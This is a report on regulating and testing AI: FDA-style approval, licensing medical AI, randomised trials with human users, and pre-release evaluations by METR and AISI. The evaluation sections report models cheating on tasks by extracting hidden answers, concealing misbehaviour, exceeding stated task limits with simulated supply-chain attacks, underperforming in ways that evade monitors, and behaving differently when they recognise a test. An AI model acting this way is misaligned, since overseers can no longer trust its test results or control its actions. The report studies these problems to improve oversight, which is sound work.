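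Carpenter and Ezell don't think these obstacles are permanent. Governments could begin with lighter rules, such as making developers register large models and report incidents, and use what they learn to develop standard tests. Unusually heavy use of computing power could reveal developers who fail to register. A veto might become practical later, as it did for drugs once the science of clinical trials had improved. Drug regulators learned from disasters that were terrible but limited. The worst AI harms might be hard to recover from, and Carpenter and Ezell admit that this is a serious weakness of learning from experience.

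### Making companies produce information

The AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the technology industry, shares some of these doubts. It thinks FDA-style approval would work best for particular applications of AI, and that testing a base model for every possible harm may be impossible. For base models, it suggests borrowing from how financial regulators handle risks to the whole financial system. The US debate has since moved towards drawing on financial regulation. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reported in July 2026 that the industry and the administration could soon agree on a regulator like the one that oversees American stockbrokers.

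The AI Now Institute's main lesson from the FDA is that a regulator can make companies produce information about their products. Before the agency existed, drug companies had little reason to find out how their drugs worked. Now they must do the research and give the FDA large amounts of internal documentation. The FDA publishes some of this with its own analysis, which sometimes contradicts the company's. Doctors and insurers can then refuse to prescribe or pay for a drug that seems unhelpful, even if the FDA has approved it.

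The AI Now Institute wants AI developers to produce evidence of benefits as well as risks, since nobody can judge whether a risk is worth taking without knowing the benefits. It criticises red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults, because the company chooses what to measure and the tests don't show whether the product works.

This is a strong argument for disclosure, but a government may not be able to get the same information without a veto. Both reports attribute much of the FDA's influence to its control over what companies can sell, and the AI Now Institute complains that large technology firms treat fines as an ordinary cost. It still thinks documentation rules alone would be a big improvement, because investigators would have records to check when something went wrong. That seems right, although companies would probably do less new research to meet such rules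 than they would to win a licence.

The FDA's funding is also a cautionary example. Drug companies have paid fees towards the agency's reviews since 1992, and the AI Now Institute objects that it must regularly submit its budgets to them. This resembles the problem of companies paying their own auditors, except that a drug company cannot switch to a more lenient regulator.

### Trials for medical AI that keeps changing

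Medical AI fits the trial model better than general-purpose AI does, because a hospital can specify the task, the patients and the outcome it wants. Even so, *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems*, by Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025), counts only 86 randomised trials of machine-learning tools worldwide by 2024. It also cites a study of 521 FDA-authorised AI devices, more than 40% of which had no clinical validation data.

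Developers normally freeze a medical model before putting it into use. Rosenthal and colleagues think this wastes language models' ability to learn from new data and doesn't fully fix how the tool works in practice, since doctors change how they use it. They propose "dynamic deployment", in which a trial tests the whole system, including the model, its users and the process for updating it. A hospital would continuously track results such as how many patients return within 30 days, and respond by retraining the model, replacing it or changing the screen that doctors see. Some researchers running early-stage drug trials have done something similar for over 30 years, using each patient's results to decide how to treat the next.

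An obvious objection to such a trial is that it doesn't show which version of the model helped. If a hospital changes the model three times in a year and its patients do better than a control group, the trial shows that the whole arrangement helped, but one of the versions may have done harm. Rosenthal and colleagues reply that patients' outcomes matter more than the contribution of each part. This is reasonable when there is a control group, but they would also allow deployments without one, and then an improvement might have nothing to do with the AI. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* describes platform trials, which deal better with the objection. Each new version enters as a separate group, and researchers retire the old ones.

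Rosenthal and colleagues accept that continual learning may be too risky for surgical robots or for systems that work without human supervision. Hospitals also can't retrain many leading models, because the companies that own them don't allow it.

### Licensing AI like a clinician

The FDA has cleared over 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow tasks. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra, 2025) argues that this approach doesn't suit models that can do many things, and suggests licensing them much as states license doctors and nurses. Under the steps set out by Penn LDI, a health policy institute, a model would pass exams, then work under supervision in approved health centres, like a doctor in residency. Its licence would state which tasks it could do, for which patients and with how much independence. It would retake updated tests every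 year, and a board could suspend it.

Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed a similar scheme in April 2026 for AI that works with little supervision. Bergman gave Penn LDI the example of a rural clinic that has lost its doctors. The AI would have to score at least as high as the median recent candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam, then treat a set number of patients while human clinicians reviewed the cases. Its first licence might let it take medical histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe without a clinician.

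Exam results are weaker evidence of competence for a model than for a person. A doctor who passes can almost certainly notice when a patient has misunderstood a question, but a model that passes may not be able to. The supervised period is meant to catch such failures. Bergman also wants each hospital to test the system on its own patients, because a product that did well in the vendor's tests can do badly elsewhere.

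In *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial published with the Bressman proposal, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) ask who would be responsible for a licensed model and whether regulators would have enough expertise. A doctor holds a licence and answers for their own mistakes, whereas one company may build a model, another may adapt it and a hospital may install it. Bressman and colleagues would make the hospital and supervising clinician liable for riskier tasks, and the developer liable as the system gains independence. To deal with the shortage of expertise, they would keep the FDA's role in assessing products before sale and rely on health systems that already know AI well.

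Another worry is that doctors on licensing boards would protect their own jobs by restricting medical AI. The Cicero Institute's *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026) would require a supermajority vote for any rule that restricts what medical AI may do. That would make it harder for doctors to block competition, but also harder to restrict a system that was hurting patients.

Utah has let software from the company Doctronic renew some prescriptions without a doctor's approval. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, is wary of the experiment. He told Penn LDI that states trying out licences should set clear standards themselves instead of leaving the terms to developers.

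## Randomised trials of AI models with human users

Licensing schemes for medical AI assume that exam results are not enough, and that a model should be observed working with people before it is trusted. Randomised trials measure the model and its user together, so they can show how much difference the user makes. Since 2024, researchers have run such trials with members of the public, clinicians, biology novices and programmers.

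### Medical advice for the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what they should do. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios, including one about a student with a sudden, severe headache. They agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that a person could reasonably suspect.

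Each participant used one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or joined a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. The researchers collected 600 answers from each of the four groups.

When the researchers gave the scenarios straight to the models, the models identified at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group's odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high as theirs. All four groups chose the correct next step roughly 43% of the time, while the models alone averaged 56.3%.

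A relevant condition came up in about 69% of the transcribed conversations, so part of the loss in accuracy happened before the user had to make a choice. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 opened with only some of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later.

The rest of the loss came when users chose among the chatbot's suggestions. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were right. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 39% were right, which is hardly better than picking from the suggestions at random. Sometimes the errors came from the models. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but the chatbot correctly told one to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room.

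Neither exam questions nor simulated patients would have predicted these results. Models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about conditions for which the people using them scored below 20%. When a language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and it had difficulty with different scenarios.

The participants were paid £2.25 to act out medical scenarios. Someone who really had the symptoms might describe them better, or might panic. Comparing the users with the models alone is also a little unfair to the users, because the models received a complete case description written by doctors. But neither problem explains why the chatbot users did worse than the control group, since both groups worked from the same scenarios.

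A better product might close some of the gap. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared different hidden instructions for the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, among adults preparing for a doctor's appointment. One version only answered health questions. The others asked about symptoms, explained what to expect and helped the user list questions for the doctor. Users reported feeling prepared in 73.8% of survey responses with these structured versions, against 57.0% with the plain one. Clinicians who did not know the study's design also rated the structured preparation as comprehensive more often (67.2% against 50.6%).

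So the instructions given to a model can matter a good deal even when the model stays the same. The clinicians' ratings and the users' ratings were not significantly correlated, so a user's satisfaction is poor evidence of good advice. The study also had no group without AI, so it cannot show that the chatbot works better than pen and paper. The researchers, who all work for Google, randomly assigned 5,960 people but analysed conversations from only 802, mainly because most of the others never started. Random assignment can't guarantee that the groups will still be comparable after losing more than 85% of the people.

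### A trial in working clinics

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, tested a model on real patients at 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi, whereas nobody in the UK experiment was ill. The staff were clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. A tool built on GPT-4o read their notes as they typed and offered advice, which they were free to ignore.

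The researchers randomised the 103 clinical officers instead of the 9,691 patients. A clinician can't forget the AI's advice on one fever before treating the next, so switching the tool on and off between patients would have made it harder to compare care with and without it. However, patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so each patient adds less information under this design.

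Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the AI prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures to one more. The adjustment probably reversed the result because patients were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic, for example, supplied 1,088 of the AI group's patients but only 401 of the control group's. The trial suggests that a large benefit is unlikely, though a small one is possible.

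The tool did improve the clinicians' notes, and reviewers more often found the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts. They judged 92% of the advice safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. As in the UK experiment, a lot of good advice went unused. Clinicians fully followed the tool's advice in only 20% of the 1,000 cases and ignored it in 23%. The experts thought 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified.

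Better notes do not necessarily lead to healthier patients. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) measured an outcome between the two, the quality of care plans, at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers wrote a plan for each patient, then could revise it after feedback from a model. Physicians at the clinic examined the same patients and assessed the plans without knowing which ones had involved AI, and laboratory tests provided a further check. Because every patient yields a plan with AI and a plan without it, such a study needs fewer patients than one that measures treatment failures. But a better plan does not always make the patient healthier.

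Deaths and hospital admissions would be more convincing outcomes, but they are rare in primary care. In the Kenyan trial they affected 17 patients in the control group and 14 in the AI group. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest difference in such events could take more than 100,000 patients. They attributed no harm to the tool, but they warn that this does not prove care with it is equally safe. Several of them work for Penda Health, which runs the clinics, so the trial was only partly an outside assessment.

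### Mental health

Trials of chatbots for anxiety and depression have produced mixed results. In a 12-week trial by Anat Schoshani and colleagues, distressed university students who used a conversational AI had lower anxiety at the end than those in face-to-face group therapy, according to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026). But Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* quotes the investigators as saying that the AI is probably "best suited as an adjunct or early intervention tool".

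*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared a purpose-built therapy chatbot, ChatGPT and no treatment over three weeks. Both chatbots reduced depressive symptoms compared with no treatment. The study was a small pilot. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health reports that it used a convenience sample of 147 people, meaning that the researchers took whoever was easy to recruit.

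*AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a longer trial, in which new and expectant mothers with access to a generative AI chatbot for a year were no less anxious or depressed than those without it. One possible reason is that most of them had few symptoms to relieve. About 1 in 8 women have depressive symptoms around the time of birth, according to *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression* (Shroff, 2026). If a trial enrolls mothers whether or not they have symptoms, even a chatbot that helps the depressed ones will barely change the average.

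The positive results deserve some caution because people in these trials report their own symptoms, and researchers cannot blind them to whether they have a chatbot. Dropout is also a problem. Of the 486 students in *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial of a wellbeing app at three American colleges, only 66% completed all four surveys, although completion rates were similar in both groups.

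### Novices in a biology laboratory

The medical trials test whether a model helps people do something good, but safety researchers also want to know whether it would help people do something dangerous. Language models have outscored experts on some written tests of laboratory knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether they help beginners do laboratory work.

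The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience, and gave them all four hours of training in using language models. They randomly assigned 77 to work with the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to work with the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked on harmless stand-ins for tasks with potential for misuse. The staff who assessed their work did not know who had used a model.

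The preregistered main outcome was finishing all three core tasks. Four people with a model (5.2%) and five without one (6.6%) did so. With only nine successes in total, this is weak evidence that the models made no difference.

### How many people a trial needs

A trial's power is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm. Suppose that 5% of people succeed at a task without a model and 10% succeed with one. The number of people needed in each group is approximately:

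n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for a 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power. The middle term reflects how much the results would vary by chance. The last term is the square of the difference between the two success rates, so detecting a small difference takes many participants.

The biology trial had about 76 people per group, less than a fifth of this number. By the same formula, it had only about a 22% chance of detecting a doubling from 5% to 10%. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to succeed, and about 75 people per group would have given them 90% power to detect that difference. But the tasks were much harder than their advisers and pilot tests had suggested. Using the internet group's actual success rate, they calculated that the trial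 had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling.

The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from the models cutting the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. The trial therefore cannot rule out that the models doubled a novice's chances, which is roughly the relative effect Hong and colleagues designed it to find. A doubling could matter a great deal if many people tried, since a rise from 5% to 10% would mean 50 more successes for every 1,000 attempts.

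Four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 13%, so it is very unlikely that mid-2025 models could get 40% of novices through these tasks in eight weeks. The trial would have clearly detected an effect large enough to turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers.

There were also signs of a smaller benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, and on 21 of them a larger share of the model group succeeded. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because the same people went through the steps in order and anyone who got ahead early would tend to stay ahead. Hong and colleagues also pooled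 the tasks and estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so the estimate is better treated as a hypothesis for the next trial.

The users may again have been part of the problem. About 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, people with a model came to see it as less helpful, while people without one grew more convinced that it would have helped them. The models also made plain errors on one of the tasks, which a novice would have struggled to notice.

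The result applies to beginners working alone with a laboratory and materials provided. Someone with more training might get more out of the same model, and Hong and colleagues say their figures may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, partly funded the trial and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, though Hong and colleagues state that funders had no authority over the design.

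### Programmers who would not work without AI

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) got a clear result from only 16 developers in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The researchers, who work at METR, randomised tasks instead of participants, so chance decided whether a developer could use AI for each of the 246 tasks. The tasks came from software projects on which the developers had an average of five years' experience. Differences in skill between developers mattered much less because each developer worked under both conditions, but 16 people are still a narrow basis for claims about programmers in general.

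Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). If the researchers had run a survey instead of a trial, they would have got the direction of the effect wrong.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who returned from the first trial, and 4% less for the 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data "only very weak evidence" for how much.

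The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI, which the study required for half of their tasks. More of them declined to take part for this reason, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part said they held back some tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. One developer finished none of the no-AI tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove some people away.

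A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take 5 hours by hand and 4.5 hours with AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI. In total, AI cuts the work from 80 hours to 40, a saving of 50%. If the developer withholds the two long tasks, the trial will show a saving of 10%. Random assignment can't correct this, because the developer withholds the tasks before they are assigned.

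METR is considering several other designs. It could pay more for a shorter and more intense trial, which might persuade people to work without AI for a while. It could set the tasks itself, which would stop developers from withholding any but would make the work less like their real jobs. Or it could assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have less reason to be selective about tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join, and the trial would have less statistical power.

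### Results that arrive after the model has gone

All the trials in the table below used models that developers have since replaced with newer ones. So did METR's second trial, which used tools from late 2025.

| Trial | Data collected | Models | Results published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | August–October 2024 | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ | February 2026 |
| Becker and colleagues | February–June 2025 | Mainly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | July 2025 |
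| Agweyu and colleagues | April–July 2025 | GPT-4o | June 2026 |
| Hong and colleagues | June–August 2025 | Claude 4, Gemini 2.5, o3 and others | February 2026 |
| Tan and colleagues | November 2025–May 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | October 2026 |

Some of this delay is avoidable. Becker and colleagues published within about a month of finishing, while Bean and colleagues took 16 months, including nearly six between submission and acceptance. But recruiting people and waiting for outcomes takes time however quickly researchers write. Two developers released new models during the eight weeks of the biology trial. Hong and colleagues added them as they came out, so their trial tested access to the best models available at the time. That may be what a policymaker wants to know, but it is less informative about any particular model.

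Trials of dangerous abilities are better at showing risk than at ruling it out. If an outdated model had greatly helped novices with a dangerous task, a newer one would probably help them at least as much, unless its safeguards were better. A finding of little or no help is weaker evidence about newer models, because the next one may help substantially.

Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but don't know whether people who use them for medical advice will benefit. The models in their trial could already name a relevant condition almost every time. More medical knowledge alone would therefore not have helped users much, but a model that asked them better questions might have.

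The control group goes out of date as well. Tan and colleagues cite a poll in which 1 in 4 American adults said they used AI tools for health advice. If researchers repeated the UK experiment today and let the control group do what they normally do at home, some would use a chatbot. Researchers can block AI tools, as Hong and colleagues did, but the trial then compares the model with a way of working that people are abandoning.

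### When the model acts alone

All these trials measure what people achieve, which suits a model that gives advice but suits an agent less well, because an agent may work for hours with nobody watching. METR has already had a mild form of this problem. Some of its developers ran several agents at once while doing other work, so they found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

Researchers could still randomly assign tasks to an agent or a person and compare the finished work. That would show whether the agent did the job, but not how it behaved while doing it. An agent that fixed a bug but also deleted files it had no permission to touch would count as a success unless someone recorded the deletion. Such misconduct may also be rare, or occur only when the agent has particular tools and permissions, so a trial of ordinary work might never reveal it. To study an agent's conduct, evaluators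 therefore have to set up the relevant situations themselves and read the logs of what the agent did.

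## Outside tests of models before release

Outside groups do much of this work shortly before a model's release, when the developer can still fix a fault or delay the launch. METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published on 26 June 2026, is a useful example because METR explained in detail what went wrong with the measurement.

### One test from start to finish

The tester and the developer first agree on access. METR (2026) worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report before publication. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although companies supply model access and tokens, the units of text used to measure a model's use. METR does not say how many days it had to test Sol.

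OpenAI then supplied the final model and a "railfree" version without the usual guardrails. With guardrails, a model may refuse to write attack code, and the tester can't tell whether it could have written it. METR could also read the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI also sent updated answers to a questionnaire about the model. METR had tried something similar with GPT-5 in 2025 and found that OpenAI's answers made it more confident that its measurements weren't misleading, though it still had to trust those answers.

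For its tasks, METR used a set of software problems that would take a skilled person anything from a short time to many hours. The result is a "50% time horizon". As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, this is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. It does not measure how long the model can run. Evaluators fit a curve to the results, typically of this form:

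success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a person would need, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 10 hours and b is 1, the model succeeds on about 91% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 40-hour tasks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sometimes reports an 80% horizon instead, which for the same model would be 2.5 hours, so the two kinds of figure aren't directly comparable.

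The next step is elicitation, which means getting the model to show what it can do. A language model only produces text, so the tester connects it to a harness, a program that lets it run commands, see the results and try again. METR has its own harness, and OpenAI sent a guide to setting up OpenAI's harness, Codex. A poor harness can make a capable model look weak. The wording of the instructions matters too, and METR thinks it can affect how often a model cheats.

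Cheating was the main problem when METR scored the results. Sol sometimes exploited bugs in the test or broke the rules of the task. In one case it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its harness. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted those attempts.

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
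|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the range where the tasks are reliable |

None of these treatments is satisfactory. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for stealing the answer. Excluding all such attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks, which are the most informative for a model this capable. METR may also have missed some cheating, which would make even the lowest estimate too high. AISI found cheating in all of its own cyber evaluations and warns that its monitor probably doesn't catch every case.

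METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Seven months earlier, it had been able to estimate GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion seems reasonable, but it relies partly on the developer's own evidence, and the long-term trend is a poor guide if a model departs from it.

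OpenAI then reviewed the draft. METR says the two had an informal understanding that the review would cover only confidential information, and that METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. However, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

Developers often summarise outside tests in a model's system card. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September. According to Futurum's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, AISI found that Astra sometimes went beyond its task even when the instructions explicitly stated the limits. In a minority of cases it carried out simulated supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people install. Apollo Research had mixed results but found that Astra falsified data much less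 often than Sol. The software company MindStudio reports that Apollo had only about three days with the model.

Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Later that month, AISI reported that in a new evaluation, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

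### Why a result is a lower bound

In April 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking abilities. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level "capture the flag" challenges, in which it must break into a system and retrieve hidden data. No model could complete any of these challenges before April 2025.

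AISI also gave the model a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, and the model was still improving up to that limit, so it would probably have done better with more tokens.

AISI explains that testers limit tokens, steps, time or spending to keep tests affordable and comparable. These limits used to make little difference because models got stuck early and wasted any extra budget, but they now matter much more. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the leading models' estimated 80% horizon on cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14.

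Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low token limit cuts off the hardest ones first. In AISI's tests, no model finished the 32-step attack with a limit below 30 million tokens. The limit also affects how fast AI seems to be progressing, because newer models make better use of a large token budget. Over the past year, the trend in cyber horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

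Scores also depend on how many attempts the model gets. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a common measure called pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − 0.95^k, which is 23% for 5 attempts and 92% for 50. An attacker who can keep trying without getting caught needs only one success, so the average success rate can understate the danger. Real attempts may not be independent, since a model can make the same mistake every time.

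More computing doesn't always raise a model's score. On HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computing helps most when the model can check its own work, for example by running code. If the score stays flat as a tester keeps raising the budget, that is stronger evidence that the model is near its limit, at least with those tools.

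Limited tests can still be useful for comparing models. In July 2026, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation jointly found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, was behind the leading closed American models on cyber tasks. But a comparison can mislead if the testing budget is small, because the stronger model may gain more from a larger budget.

A test can also exaggerate how dangerous a model would be in practice. AISI's simulated network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI had also told the model to attack and given it access to the network. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had got in. The model failed a separate test involving industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computers before reaching the equipment, so the failure is little evidence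 of whether it could attack the equipment itself.

### When a model passes every test

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test; 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar games; and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability. Two models that both score 100% may differ greatly in ability, because the test has no harder tasks to separate them.

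Time horizons have the same problem. If a model succeeds on nearly every task, the curve doesn't fall to 50% anywhere in the data, and the evaluator has to guess where it would. This helps explain why one of METR's ranges for Sol went up to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

Testers can respond by writing harder tests. AISI started in 2023 with questions in a chat window, then moved to capture-the-flag challenges and simulated networks. It now plans to add networks with active monitoring and defence, because undefended ones will soon be so easy that they won't distinguish the best models from one another. But hard tasks take a lot of work to create. A 270-hour task takes one person nearly seven weeks of full-time work, and a tester who wants to measure how long people take would need several people to do it.

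When a model passes the hardest tests, its developer can also no longer cite its failures as evidence that it lacks the ability to cause serious harm. The developer must instead show that its safeguards will stop people from misusing that ability, and outsiders need to test the same version of those safeguards that will be released.

AISI could not properly test the final configuration of GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with the model's cyber safeguards and that its own external testing campaigns had confirmed the fix. Transformer concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. That may be a little harsh, since OpenAI had at least commissioned outside testing, but nobody independent of OpenAI's process had verified the result.

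### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. A model with this ability could behave unusually well or deliberately underperform during a test. Futurum reports that under adversarial testing, Astra could underperform in ways that evaded monitors designed to detect it.

The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a 2025 study by Apollo Research and the MATS research programme, which used 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets and found that leading models were surprisingly good at recognising tests. That autumn, Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had told its testers it would prefer them to be honest about what was happening. The testers admitted that this test was "somewhat clumsy".

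A more realistic test might not solve the problem. In April 2026, AISI put an AI agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and tried to remove clues about where it was. The agent still identified AISI and one of its human operators. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that this model could often distinguish tests from real use even when it didn't say so.

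*User awareness in frontier models*, an August 2026 Transluce study by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, tested a related ability, recognising the user. The researchers gave Claude models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. They used 280 identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. The model saw the user's email address and a short note about their background.

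The researchers then gave the model four tasks that had nothing to do with the user's identity. It had to say how confident it was that it would do what it had said it would do in an ethical dilemma, estimate its chance of solving hard questions, grade another answer, and respond to requests that were close to harmful.

The effects were small on average. The model's confidence in its own behaviour was 1.4 percentage points lower with well-known AI figures than with ordinary users, and its grades were 0.11 points lower out of 10. The invented colleagues produced smaller changes in the same direction, so the employer seems to matter as well as the name. Some individuals had a much larger effect. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads work on Claude's character at Anthropic, the model's confidence fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat a borderline request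 as suspicious.

Zhong and colleagues then tested Askell's identity on 24 models from six families. Her name lowered the confidence of 22 of them, and the change was statistically significant for 16. Older models often wrote in their reasoning that they recognised the user. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 30% of cases. The latest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3%, though their behaviour still changed. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among recent models, at 63%.

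The changes weren't obviously harmful, and the study used short prompts instead of important real work. It also tested whether models recognise a user, which is different from recognising a test. But safety tests often use made-up people and companies, so they could miss behaviour that appears only with real ones. An evaluator who logs in with a work email address might also affect the result, and reading the model's reasoning would probably not reveal that effect.

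The AISI report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found in December that many of the properties that make it possible to catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that test environments "cannot be trusted alone" and that auditors must find a way to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't suspect that anyone is looking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replied that checking random conversations doesn't help anyone anticipate new problems. Both points seem right. Samples of real use show how a model behaves in situations that have already come up, but a test can create new ones. There is also no public use to sample before a model is released.

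Developers often use a model internally before release, though. OpenAI monitored its own staff's use of Sol and told METR about incidents of misbehaviour. METR found this reassuring. Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and OpenAI noticed, so METR thought OpenAI would probably notice something worse too. METR also gave OpenAI credit for not training Sol to make its reasoning look better, since such training could have taught it to hide its intentions.

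By the same argument, METR might worry more about a later model that appeared to behave much better, since it could have learned to avoid detection. Good behaviour is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester knows how the developer got rid of the misbehaviour. METR says an ordinary pre-release test can't establish this, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

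### What developers want from outside tests

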